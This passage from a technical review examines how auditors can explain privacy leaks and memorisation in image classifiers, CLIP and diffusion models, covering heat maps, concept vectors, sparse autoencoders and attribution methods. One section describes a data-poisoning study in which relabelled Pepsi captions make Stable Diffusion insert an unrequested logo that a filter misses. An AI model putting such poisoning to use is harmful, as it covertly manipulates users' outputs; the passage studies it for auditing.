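Using ALBEF's matching probability as the output could reverse the distortion. If ALBEF gives the typical picture a 99% probability of matching its text and the odd one 60%, the factors are 0.0099 and 0.24, so the odd picture would have a map 24 times brighter. Chang and colleagues don't specify the output, so it's unclear whether either distortion affects their maps. An auditor can avoid both by taking the gradient of the score *z* instead of the probability.

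Gradients also describe only the effect of very small changes. To test whether the bright patches matter, an auditor could blur the ten brightest and measure the posterior for "wings" again. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.35, but blurring ten random patches lowers it only to 0.57, ALBEF relies on the bright patches. The random comparison is needed because blurring makes any picture look slightly odd, which could lower the posterior by itself.

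This test should be run separately on high-risk and low-risk images. Li and colleagues' evidence that ALBEF's maps can locate objects comes from ordinary photographs, and the maps may not be reliable for unusual ones, such as an airplane seen nose-on.

Another useful check is to replace the weights in ALBEF's fusion encoder with random numbers and recalculate the maps. An airplane often stands out from the sky by its edges and colours alone. If the map still outlines the airplane, its shape comes from the picture and not from anything the fusion encoder learned about the word "airplane". If the map changes completely, it depends on what ALBEF learned, although ALBEF could still have learned the wrong thing about wings.

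Passing these tests would make the maps trustworthy as explanations of ALBEF, though not of the classifier that leaks.

### When the image matches its text

Chang and colleagues also describe a case in which ALBEF may process the picture well but ConceptLens still fails. They tested whether an advertiser could make an image generator add a brand logo that nobody had asked for. They collected 125 pictures with clear Pepsi branding, captioned them automatically, and changed "pepsi cola" to "cola" in the captions. They duplicated these pictures to make 500, then fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them and 100,000 ordinary captioned pictures.

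The generator gradually learned to add the logo to pictures of cola. After four passes through the data, 3.4% of the pictures it generated had a logo that people could recognise immediately as Pepsi's. After ten passes, the figure was 54.8%.

ConceptLens could not have filtered out the pictures beforehand, because a can of Pepsi is a can of cola and the picture still matches its caption. Chang and colleagues say that the concept shift is too weak to catch, and they don't report a detection rate. ConceptLens did catch every picture when an attacker had changed "dog" to "cat" in the caption, because the caption was then false.

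An auditor might reveal the logo by adding "Pepsi" to the text, but only if they already suspected that brand. Similarly, Chang and colleagues say that a filter that looks for logos in generated pictures would struggle with a completely new brand.

A leaking image could escape detection in the same way. Suppose a classifier memorises a CIFAR-10 airplane picture because of an unusual pattern on the plane's tail. The picture would fit "this is an image of an airplane" as well as any other, its wings would be clearly visible, and ALBEF's attention could be perfectly sharp. The measurements would not reveal the tail's role unless the auditor had thought to mention the tail.

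## Looking for the cause inside the classifier that leaks

If a classifier memorised an airplane by the pattern on its tail, the evidence is inside the classifier, and ALBEF has no access to it. Other methods use the classifier's own activations, gradients or weights. Researchers designed most of these methods to explain why a network gives an image a particular label, not why the image leaks.

Suppose classifiers that never trained on this airplane recognise it by its outline with 99% confidence, or 4.6 on LiRA's scale. One that did train on it also uses the tail and reaches 99.9%, or 6.9. A perfect explanation of the label "airplane" would point mostly to the outline, which accounts for two thirds of the higher score. But the outline accounts for none of the leak, because the classifiers that never trained on the airplane use it too.

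### Heat maps of the leaking classifier

The cat behind the red net comes from a study by Khalil and colleagues, who used heat maps of the target model itself to try to explain why images leak from a classifier that generalises well. To get such a classifier, they trained a small DenseNet on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on large weights and dropout, which switches off random units during training. These measures raised test accuracy from 87.9% to 91.8%, but lowered the AUC of membership inference only from 60.3% to 56.0%. The researchers then set an attack to wrongly flag 1% of non-members, and called the training images it correctly flagged vulnerable.

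They plotted the network's internal features with t-SNE, which tends to place images with similar features close together on a two-dimensional plot. Each class formed a cluster, and the vulnerable images lay mainly at the edges. This fits the general finding that leaking images are unusual for their class. However, t-SNE distorts distances, so measuring each image's distance from the centre of its class in the original features would be better evidence.

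Khalil and colleagues compared Grad-CAM heat maps for a row of images near the class centres and a row of the most vulnerable images from each class. In the typical images, Grad-CAM marked pixels that belong to the general pattern of the class. In the vulnerable ones, it generally marked other things, such as the net, the rear light of a car, or the people riding on a truck. They concluded that the network had overfitted to details of those particular images.

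This evidence consists of examples. The main text gives neither the number of vulnerable images nor a rule for deciding which pixels are relevant, so there is no rate to compare between the groups. The images in the two rows differ in how typical they are as well as in whether they leak. A fairer comparison would include images the attack did not identify from the edges of the clusters. If Grad-CAM marks nets and rear lights in those too, its marking of irrelevant pixels is a sign that an image is unusual, not that it was memorised.

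The choice of images is another reason for doubt, because an attack based on loss also flags images that the network would fit well even without training on them. At this threshold, such images would presumably make up about 1% of the training images. If the attack flagged 2% of the training images, roughly half of the "vulnerable" ones would be such images. Khalil and colleagues don't report what share the attack flagged.

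An auditor with shadow models could do much better by computing the map for the same picture in models that were trained on it and models that were not. The map might mark the net even in a classifier not trained on the picture, because the net covers the cat. Only a difference between the two sets of maps would link the net to memorisation.

Khalil and colleagues also tried a defence based on the clusters. It blends the network's output for a picture with the output for the centre of its predicted class, and changes the output most for pictures far from that centre. The attack's advantage over guessing fell from 15.4% to 7.7%, with no loss of accuracy. Blending outputs in this way can hide differences in loss whatever caused them, so the result doesn't confirm that being at the edge causes the leak.

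### Features that predict the label only in the training set

Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, base their method on comparing the classifier with a model trained on other data. Their example is a network that recognises public figures, whose training set includes a photograph of Tony Blair with a distinctive pink background. The most influential region was Blair's face in three test photographs of him, but the background in the training photograph. They call this an idiosyncratic use of features because the pink background predicts "Tony Blair" in the training set but not among photographs in general.

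One photograph proves little, but Leino and Fredrikson turned the idea into an attack. They assume that the features of a class are independent and follow bell curves, with the same variance σ² in the training set as in the whole population. For class *y*, feature *j* has an average of μ̂ in the training set and μ\* in the population. If a picture is equally likely to be a member or a non-member beforehand, then:

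$$\Pr[\text{member} \mid x,y] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x+b)}}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\hat\mu_{yj}-\mu^*_{yj}}{\sigma_j^2}, \qquad b = \sum_j \frac{\mu_{yj}^{*2}-\hat\mu_{yj}^{2}}{2\sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose one feature measures how pink the background is, from 0 to 1. It averages 0.1 over all photographs of a politician, but 0.3 over those in the training set, because several come from the same press conference. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the weight *w* is 0.2/0.09 ≈ 2.2 and *b* is about −0.44. A photograph with an entirely pink background has an 86% chance of being a member, and one with no pink has a 39% chance.

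An attacker doesn't know these averages. But in a linear classifier that fits the assumptions, the weight on each feature is μ̂/σ², so the classifier itself gives the training average away. The attacker trains a reference model on other data from the same population and subtracts its weights from the target's. In the example, that is 3.3 − 1.1 = 2.2. (Leino and Fredrikson call the reference model a proxy model, but it is a classifier like the target and has nothing to do with image-text models such as ALBEF.)

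Deep networks need an extra step, because the same unit can respond to different things in two networks, even if both have the same design and training data. Leino and Fredrikson therefore keep the target's lower layers and train only the layers above them on other data, so that both models use the same features. They also replace each weight with the feature's influence, which is the average gradient between zero and the picture's own activations *z*:

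$$\chi_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}(tz)\,dt$$

Here *g* is the part of the network that turns these activations into a class score.

The attack uses the target's full weights and a separate dataset to estimate the probability of membership. An auditor can break this probability down by feature, because each product *w_j x_j* measures how much one feature contributed. These products explain a leak more directly than Grad-CAM does. In tests on synthetic data that met the assumptions, the attack achieved 84% of the advantage of an attack that knew the true averages. On real data it was sometimes more accurate than earlier attacks, by up to seven percentage points, but it was not compared with LiRA.

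However, the features have no names, so somebody had to look at the photograph to see that the background was pink. The attack also can't distinguish the training photographs from new ones that share the trait. A later photograph of the politician at another press conference with a pink background would get the same 86%.

A common feature also doesn't explain how a single odd picture leaks from a large dataset. One picture among 5,000 airplanes can change the average pinkness of the class by at most 0.0002. To expose that picture alone, the network would need a feature that responds to almost nothing else.

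### Testing a named concept in the classifier

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method, TCAV, that could test whether the Wide ResNet relies on wings. An auditor defines the concept by collecting some pictures with visible wings (Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 for a concept) and some random pictures, then runs both sets through the Wide ResNet up to a chosen layer. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to its boundary, *v_C*, points towards "wings" in that layer.

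The next step is to ask whether moving a picture's activations slightly in this direction would raise its score for "airplane":

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C, \qquad \text{TCAV}_C = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_C(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Here *f(x)* is the layer's activations for picture *x*, *h_k* computes the score for class *k* from them, and *X_k* is the set of pictures in that class. If the class score would rise for 80 of 100 airplane pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8, regardless of how large each rise is.

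Even a randomly chosen set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore typically train the vector 500 times, with different random pictures each time, and accept the concept only if the TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

This test catches meaningless vectors, but a vector that mixes two concepts can still pass. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because CEOs are often pictured in suits. Pictures with wings usually contain sky, so a "wings" vector could mostly represent sky. To prevent this, the auditor can replace the random pictures with pictures of airplanes in the sky whose wings are out of view. The result is close to what Kim and colleagues call a relative concept vector.

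To apply TCAV to leakage, the auditor would calculate its score separately for the high-risk and low-risk airplanes. Suppose moving towards "wings" would raise the airplane score for 18 of 20 low-risk images and 12 of 20 high-risk ones. That would suggest the classifier relies on wings less consistently in the images that leak. With groups this small, though, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

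Even a clear gap would show only how the trained classifier treats wings, not what it stored. To find that out, the auditor has to return to the shadow models and train a new "wings" vector in each one, because their internal directions don't match. The auditor can then check whether training on the nose-on airplane moves its activations towards "wings". If training raises the picture's score but doesn't move it along the "wings" vector, missing wings may explain why the network did badly on the picture at first, but the network must have memorised something else.

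### Letting the network supply the concepts

TCAV would find the pattern on the tail only if somebody thought to collect pictures of it. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by learning directions from the activations themselves. It is a small network that takes in an activation vector *x*, turns it into a long list of features *z*, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\top (x-b)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^\top z + b$$

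The matrices *W* and the vector *b* are learned, and σ sets most features to zero. Training rewards an accurate copy that uses few features at once. There might be 1,024 features, of which 32 are active for any one picture. People then try to name a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

These names may not fit the features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features from CLIP, an image-text model, and DINOv2 with human labels on photographs, including 312 bird attributes such as belly pattern. For each attribute, they searched for up to three features that were active in the same pictures. A combination usually matched better than one feature alone, because autoencoders often split a concept across features. One feature might respond to stripes and another to bellies, so only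 the two together match "striped belly".

A match can still be a coincidence, so Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. If a bird's solid belly becomes striped, the features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. Their score is the average change in the features for the added attribute minus the average change in the features for the removed attribute. If editing increases the share of pictures in which the "striped" features are active by 50 percentage points and decreases it for the "solid" features by 30, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

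The trained autoencoders passed a basic check, since untrained ones scored almost zero. For one common type trained on the bird photographs, the match with people's labels improved as the autoencoder grew to 2,048 features, but the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger autoencoders evidently found features that accompany an attribute without responding to it. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

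All the autoencoders matched the bird attributes much less well than simple linear classifiers trained on labels for each attribute. TCAV gets its vectors from similar classifiers, so it is probably the better tool when an auditor already suspects a particular concept, such as wings. An autoencoder is worth using mainly when nobody has a suspicion.

Automatic naming is also unreliable. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) had a large image-text model describe each feature from the five samples that activated it most. They then used CLIP to check how well each description fitted its own pictures compared with the other descriptions. The correct description ranked first 45% of the time and in the top five 79%. An earlier method scored 15% and 31%, but it produced 1,391 visual descriptions rather than 470, so each probably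 had more competitors. The check itself relies on an image-text model, which brings back the proxy problem.

An auditor could investigate a leak by training an autoencoder on the target classifier's activations and looking for features that are more active in high-risk images. The autoencoder might well miss the most important detail, because it reduces its error mainly by learning patterns that recur in many pictures, and a pattern on one airplane's tail adds almost nothing to the total error. The trace of a memorised picture may therefore be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The auditor could sensibly also check whether the reconstruction error is larger in models that trained on the picture.

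### Which layers and units hold a memorised image

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, searched the network itself for memorised images. They gave random wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (a set of photographed digits). A network can reproduce these labels reliably only by memorising them.

In one experiment, they reset a single layer to its random starting values, froze the others, and retrained the layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly 100% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The reset layer was retrained without those images, so the other layers must have held the necessary information. A drop in this percentage would have been harder to interpret, because retraining might have led the layer to a different solution.

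This finding agrees with Feldman and Zhang's last-layer test, but not with the common view that networks memorise in their final layers. Maini and colleagues trace that view partly to evidence that a mislabelled image's wrong label becomes predictable only near the output. Both findings can be true, because an early layer might set the image apart from others and a late layer might turn that difference into a label.

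Maini and colleagues then looked at channels, which are smaller parts of the network whose units all respond to the same pattern across the picture. For each image, they removed one channel at a time until the prediction changed, always choosing the channel that mattered most to that image and least to the rest. This took an average of 5.1 removals for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The removed channels were scattered over many layers in much the same way for both kinds of image.

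Needing to remove only a few channels does not prove that those channels store the image. The network may barely fit a wrong label that conflicts with everything else it has learned, in which case a little damage anywhere might be enough to change the prediction. Removing five random channels would be a useful comparison.

Maini and colleagues' training method, example-tied dropout, gives stronger evidence that a network can keep memorised details separate. Some units are always active during training, while each image also has a few units of its own that are active only when the network trains on that image. Switching off these extra units in a CIFAR-10 network cut accuracy on the mislabelled images from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7%. Most of the images with supposedly correct labels that the network then got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the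 original dataset. But the method only works if the developer uses it from the start of training, and it doesn't show where an ordinary network keeps such details.

Most leaking images have correct labels. Maini and colleagues also tested unusual images that were correctly labelled. They could reset any single layer, retrain it on typical images alone, and still get 100% accuracy on the unusual ones. That makes these images even harder to trace to a particular layer than the mislabelled ones, though the result is less conclusive because the model can also use general features to label them correctly.

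Labels play no part in the work of Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*. They studied self-supervised encoders, which learn from unlabelled pictures, often by giving similar vectors to altered copies of the same picture. An encoder that has trained on a picture should bring its copies closer together. If *d_in* is the average distance between the copies in encoders that trained on the picture, and *d_out* is the distance in those that did not, the memorisation score is:

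$$\frac{d_{\text{out}} - d_{\text{in}}}{d_{\text{out}} + d_{\text{in}}}$$

With distances of 0.6 and 0.2, for instance, the score is 0.5. Wang and colleagues can apply this measure to the output of any layer. These are average scores from a small network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Layer | 100 random images | 50 most memorised images | 50 least memorised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.144 | 0.003 |
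| 4 | 0.183 | 0.402 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.308 | 0.817 | 0.073 |

The scores accumulate with depth because each layer's output depends on all the layers before it, so higher scores in late layers don't by themselves show that those layers memorise more. For the random images, every layer after the first adds a similar amount, between 0.027 and 0.034. In a small vision transformer, the layers that process each patch separately added more than the attention layers did (0.022 against 0.010 in the last block). An auditor who studies only attention would therefore miss much of the memorisation in such a network.

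The choice of layer also affects which images look most memorised. Layers 1 and 8 had only 16 of their top 100 images in common, compared with 94 for layers 7 and 8. An explanation that fits the top images at an early layer may not fit those that leak through the output.

Wang and colleagues found that many individual units in these encoders respond strongly to single training images. In classifiers trained with labels, units were sensitive to whole classes instead. So an auditor who finds the five channels that matter most for the nose-on airplane should expect them to respond to other pictures too. If those pictures all show tarmac, "tarmac" becomes a candidate explanation. If they have nothing in common, there may be no concept to name.

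### Tracing a concept back to training images

Once an auditor has a direction for a concept, they can estimate which training images led the network to learn it. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* for two concepts, "snake" and a texture that changes from fine detail to a smooth area. They trained networks on a tenth of ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise each concept from a hidden layer. They then ranked the training images by their importance to the probe using TRAK, a method that estimates how much each training image affects a given prediction.

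The images ranked highest for "snake" showed whole snakes in deep layers and snake-like textures in an early layer. When the researchers limited the probe to a few units, nearly all the images at both ends of the ranking had a scale-like honeycomb texture. This could help an auditor correct a direction's name, since one called "snake" may be closer to "scales".

Konz and colleagues then removed the 10,000 highest-ranked images, about 8% of the training set, and retrained the networks. The probes recognised both concepts as accurately as before. The researchers take this as some evidence that a network learns a concept from a broad range of images and that no small group of them is essential.

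The evidence is weaker than it looks, because nothing was removed from the probe's own training set, which contained about 2,200 snake pictures. The probe could have learned to recognise snakes from features that the network had developed for other animals. For the texture concept, the probe was tested on only 20 pictures, so a small change in accuracy would not have shown up.

If concepts form in this diffuse way, tracing the concept "wings" back to the training set will not identify the cause of a leak. It would produce a long list of ordinary airplane images, few of which leak, and removing any one of them would make little difference.

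It would make more sense to trace the score of the leaking picture itself. That picture would probably come first on the list, followed by its neighbours, which an auditor can check for a shared trait. If the next four pictures are also airplanes seen nose-on, the auditor can name the trait and test a prediction about it. The onion experiments suggest that removing those four should make the remaining one leak more.

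## When the leaking model has its own text attention: CLIP and image generators

ConceptLens needs ALBEF because a classifier can't process text such as "wings". Some leaking models do process text, so an auditor can measure concepts in them directly. CLIP, for example, has separate encoders for pictures and text and calculates how similar any picture is to any sentence. It has no cross-attention, but most text-to-image generators have it because they use the words of a prompt to build a picture.

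Doing without a proxy makes a high score harder to interpret. Suppose a CLIP model was trained on the truck photograph with the caption "an airplane with its wings". ALBEF would probably give the pair a low matching score, but the CLIP model might give it a high one, because training pushed the picture and the caption together. A high score for "wings" could therefore mean that the picture shows wings or that the model memorised the caption. To tell which, the auditor still needs a model that was not trained on the pair.

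### The captions that CLIP memorises

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, built this comparison into a measure called CLIPMem. CLIP has the same kind of contrastive objective as ALBEF, so Wang and colleagues define the alignment of picture *I* and caption *T* in a model *f* relative to unrelated pictures and captions:

$$a_f(I,T) = s_f(I,T) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{t}\, s_f(I,t) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\, s_f(i,T)$$

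Here *s_f* is the similarity, and the averages run over unrelated captions *t* and pictures *i* that the model did not train on. CLIPMem is the alignment in a model that trained on the pair, minus the alignment in one that did not. If the similarity is 0.70 with training and 0.35 without, and all the averages are 0.10, the alignments are 0.50 and 0.15, so CLIPMem is 0.35. An easy pair might have an alignment of 0.50 in both models, which gives a CLIPMem of zero.

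Wang and colleagues trained two CLIP models on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five captions each. Each model had about 70,000 training pairs, and 5,000 of the first model's pairs were missing from the second's. Those 5,000 pairs had an average memorisation score of 0.438, after rescaling so that 1 is the strongest. Pairs that both models trained on scored about the same as pairs that neither trained on.

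The ten most memorised pairs include captions such as "A person is taken in this very picture" and "I am unable to see an image above". The ten least memorised have precise captions, such as one that describes a yellow and blue fire hydrant surrounded by leaves. Another of these ten shows a street sign that reads "Thelonius Monk Circle". Few pictures can show those words, but the caption also mentions a blue street sign, and the model could learn what that looks like from many other pictures. So an unusual detail doesn't by itself cause a pair to be memorised.

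To test whether bad captions cause memorisation, Wang and colleagues shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 pairs and trained again. The shuffled pairs had an average memorisation score of 0.586, against 0.440 for the rest. The pictures were ordinary COCO photographs, so the result matches Carlini and colleagues' finding for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels.

Unusual pairs with accurate captions also score highly, and they seem to be more useful to the model than badly captioned ones. Wang and colleagues removed the most memorised pairs and retrained. Removing up to about 100 pairs improved ImageNet accuracy compared with removing random ones, but the advantage reversed somewhere between 400 and 800 removals. They suggest that the top of the list is mostly bad captions, followed by unusual pairs that help the model learn rare kinds of picture. A similar test on a classifier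 supports this. When they gave 200 CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, the benefit of removing memorised images peaked at about 200 removals.

The caption also seems to affect which pictures the image encoder memorises. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP's image encoder with one trained on the same photographs without captions. The encoders' lists of their 500 most memorised images had only 47 in common. Two random selections of 500 from 5,000 would share about 50, so an image's place on one list is almost no help in predicting its place on the other. An auditor therefore can't explain leaks from CLIP by pointing to pictures that are unusual for another kind of model.

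It is less clear which encoder memorises more. Wang and colleagues conclude that the text encoder does, but they tested the text encoder with different captions for the same photograph and the image encoder with different crops, which are not equivalent changes. They also give the same average score, 0.209, for the text encoder in one place and the image encoder in another.

Each CLIPMem score also depends on just two models, so chance in training affects it more than it affects LiRA. The second model is trained without any of the 5,000 pairs. If two of those pairs are near-copies, both may look memorised, because the first model was trained on both and the second on neither.

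CLIPMem gives one number for a whole image-caption pair, but an auditor could extend it to single words. For a picture captioned "a woman opening the trunk of her car", the auditor could replace "trunk" with "door" and recalculate the difference between the models. If the difference falls from 0.35 to 0.10, the first model has stored something specific to "trunk". If it hardly changes, the memorised link involves the rest of the caption.

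### Attention when a generator copies an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a prompt. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, each position in the emerging picture divides its attention among the prompt's tokens (words, pieces of words and special markers), whereas in ALBEF a word divides its attention among the patches of a picture.

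In *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) compared 500 ordinary prompts with memorised prompts, which make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce training images. With ordinary prompts, more than 80% of the attention went to a marker at the start of the prompt. This marker contains no information about the prompt, because the text encoder processes it before the words. With memorised prompts, much more of the attention went to particular words, or to the end marker and the padding after it. Ren and colleagues call these trigger tokens.

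They measure how widely the attention spreads at step *t* by its entropy, *E_t*, which is the logarithm of the effective number of patches described earlier, but computed from the average attention on each token. Late in generation, attention that concentrates on trigger tokens has higher entropy than normal, because ordinary attention is even more concentrated. Suppose an ordinary prompt puts 90% of the attention on the start marker and 1% on each of ten other tokens. The entropy is 0.56. If a memorised prompt puts 10% on the start marker, 25% on each of three trigger tokens and 15% spread evenly over the other seven, the entropy is 1.85.

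At the beginning of generation the order reverses. The model needs most of an ordinary prompt to work out what the picture should contain, while a few trigger tokens are enough to reproduce a memorised image. Ren and colleagues therefore base their detection score on the last fifth of the steps:

$$D = \frac{1}{T_D}\sum_{t=0}^{T_D-1}\left(E_t + \left|E_t^{\text{sum}} - E_T^{\text{sum}}\right|\right)$$

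Steps count down from *T* to 0, *T_D* is a fifth of *T*, and *E*^sum is the part of the entropy that comes from the end marker and padding. The score needs almost no extra computation. In two of the network's sixteen layers, the entropy differs clearly even at the first step, so it may be possible to detect a copy before the model generates it.

Whether the trigger tokens correspond to a concept depends on how the image was memorised. When a group of prompts shares a template and produces variations on the same training images, the attention falls more on the words the prompts share, which an auditor can read. When one prompt reproduces one image exactly, more of the attention goes to the end marker and padding. These encode the whole prompt, so the attention doesn't single out a concept, even though it comes from the leaking model itself rather than a proxy.

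Attention can also show which part of a picture is a copy. In the last denoising step, copied regions attend unusually strongly to the final text token. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024) uses this pattern to produce a mask over the copied region. If the model copies a living room but varies the curtains, the mask should cover the room but not the curtains. A person can then name what the mask covers, such as a sofa, but the name doesn't explain why the model copied it.

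There is some evidence that this attention helps cause the copying. Ren and colleagues report that changing how the attention spreads during generation reduces copying while preserving image quality. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) takes a similar approach and weakens cross-attention at the points most critical to memorisation. These points differ from prompt to prompt, so an auditor who finds them for one image can't assume they matter for another.

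### When the caption is not the cause

Weakening the attention changes what the model generates from a prompt, but the image could remain in the network. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) found signs of this with a test that takes an image, with or without its caption. They feed the image to the denoiser at a fixed noise level, feed the output back in, and repeat. The model retains the image if the result stays close to the original. The highest noise level at which this happens is the image's critical scale.

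Comparing the critical scale with the caption and with an empty one shows how much the caption contributes:

$$\Delta = \log \sigma_c(\text{image, caption}) - \log \sigma_c(\text{image, no caption})$$

If an image has a critical scale of 3 with its caption and 0.5 without, the gap is log 6, or about 1.8.

López Amado and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 70 images that it reproduces exactly, 24 that it reproduces in part, and 94 other training images. They compared it with an earlier score by Wen and colleagues, which measures how much the caption changes the model's noise prediction. They also gave the memorised images each other's captions, to see whether the scores could recognise the right pairs. The table gives the AUC for each test:

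| Score | Exact copies vs other training images | Partial copies vs other training images | Exact copies, right vs swapped caption | Partial copies, right vs swapped caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, caption only | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.606 | 0.184 |
| Wen and colleagues, caption and image | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.887 | 0.696 |
| Critical-scale gap | 0.857 | 0.824 | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Average size of the gap at each location | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.865 | 0.458 |

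A score based on the caption alone detects memorised prompts almost perfectly, but it doesn't reliably match a prompt to its image. For partial copies, it usually ranks the wrong caption higher, probably because most of the swapped captions came from exact copies, which tend to have higher scores. To explain why a particular image leaks, an auditor needs a score that also depends on the image.

All the images in this test were training images, so the AUCs measure how well a score detects reproduction and are not comparable with LiRA's. Membership inference can still identify a training image that the model never reproduces.

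Some memorised images had a higher critical scale with no caption than with a wrong one, which suggests that the model had stored them independently of their captions. López Amado and colleagues checked this by masking a quarter of each image and having the model fill in the missing part without a caption. The images with the most negative gaps generally had the most accurate reconstructions. Such cases are rare, but no analysis of trigger tokens could explain them.

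### Tracing a generated concept to training images

An auditor may instead want to know where a concept in a generated picture came from. If a generator draws Pikachu in pencil, the rights holder cares about Pikachu, not the pencil style. An attribution method that considers the whole picture may mostly find other pencil drawings.

Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, adapted TRAK, the method that Konz and colleagues used to trace "snake", to isolate one concept. It works as follows:

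1. For each training image, it calculates noisy versions of the image by running the generator's steps in reverse. This avoids adding random noise, which would make the results less stable.
2. At each noise level, it finds the change in the model's weights that would steer generation towards that training image.
3. For the concept, it compares the model's noise predictions for two prompts, such as "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". The difference is the direction that "Pikachu" adds. It then finds the change in the weights that would steer generation further in that direction.
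4. It scales the changes at every noise level to the same length, so that no single level dominates, and compresses them.
5. It scores each training image by how well its change matches the concept's.

If *g_i* is the combined change for training image *i* and *g_c* is the one for the concept, the score is:

$$\text{influence}(i,c) = g_c^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

The matrix *H* gives less weight to directions that many training images share. Park and colleagues trace the concept in one picture by calculating *g_c* along the steps that generated it. They use many generated pictures to trace the concept in general.

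The first test of the method used coloured shapes. The training set had red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, but no red triangles. When the model generated a red triangle, 80% of the ten training images ranked highest for "triangle" contained a triangle, and 90% of those ranked highest for "red" were red. Two earlier methods found triangles 100% of the time but red shapes 0% of the time, because they produce only one list for the whole picture.

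The results were similar for faces. The researchers removed every smiling man with glasses from the training set, then generated images of smiling men with glasses. Concept-TRAK's top ten contained the right attribute 97% of the time, compared with 67% for the best earlier method. For combinations that were in the training set, the earlier method did slightly better, with 96% compared with 92% for Concept-TRAK.

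Similar concepts were harder to separate. With pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, 93% of the images retrieved for cats contained the right animal, compared with 66% for tigers and 19% for jaguars. The earlier methods scored close to zero. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned about jaguars partly from similar animals. In that case, a picture of a tiger could be a correct answer, though the test counts it as an error.

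Most of these tests check whether a retrieved image contains the concept, not whether the model learned the concept from it. A search for pictures of Pikachu would therefore get a perfect score even if it ignored the generator completely.

Another test has better ground truth. Park and colleagues taught Stable Diffusion a new word from a few example images, generated pictures with it, and tried to find the examples among 100,000 other images. In a trial on 48 generated pictures, Concept-TRAK ranked 95.5% of the examples in its top ten, compared with 4% for ordinary TRAK. Without putting all the noise levels on the same scale, Concept-TRAK's rate was 56.4%. But the training changed only the new word's vector and left the rest of the network fixed, so the test doesn't show that the method can identify which images shaped the network's weights.

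The direct test is to remove the highest-ranked images, retrain, and see whether the concept weakens. Park and colleagues did not do this, for two reasons. First, it can require 64 or more training runs, and even a modest generator takes about 8 GPU-days to train. Second, if more than half the faces in a dataset have some attribute, removing half the dataset may leave plenty of examples to learn it from.

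An image can also influence a concept without leaking. As with tracing "wings" in a classifier, the highest-ranked images may be ordinary ones that the generator would never reproduce. Concept-TRAK produces a ranking, so some image always comes first, whether or not the model memorised it. An auditor could treat the top-ranked images as candidates, then test each one for memorisation with the critical scale or with a model that did not train on it.

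### Why sparse regions stay memorised longest

Concept-TRAK searches for images that share something with the output, but whether a diffusion model memorises an image seems to depend more on how few other images resemble it. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) derives a condition for this. A diffusion model that fits its training data perfectly behaves as if it placed a small cloud of probability around each training image. The model can generate new pictures between training images whose clouds overlap, but it can only generate copies of an image whose cloud is isolated.

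Let *P* be the number of training images, *N* the number of values in each one, and *p*_in(*x*) the chance that a random picture from the same source lies within a fixed distance of *x*. In the limit of very large *N*, the model memorises at *x* if:

$$\frac{1}{N}\ln p_{\text{in}}(x) < -\frac{1}{N}\ln P$$

This roughly means that fewer than one training image is expected nearby. With 50,000 training images, a picture would have about 50 neighbours if its *p*_in were one in a thousand, and 0.05 if it were one in a million.

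Merger and Goldt tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by training diffusion models on subsets of different sizes, starting with 1,000 images. For each training image, they measured the average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. As the training set grew, copying disappeared first in dense regions and lasted longest in sparse ones. The change was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sharp boundary.

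The models also copied trucks and automobiles more than airplanes and ships, whose images tend to resemble each other more, probably because of their blue backgrounds. Among celebrity portraits, those with hats varied more, and the models copied them more.

An auditor who compared the copied CIFAR-10 images with the rest might well find that "sky" was less common among the copied ones. But sky protects an image only because many other training images have it too. In a collection of indoor photographs, a single picture with a blue sky could be among the most likely to leak. A concept score therefore has to be combined with a count of the training images that share the concept.

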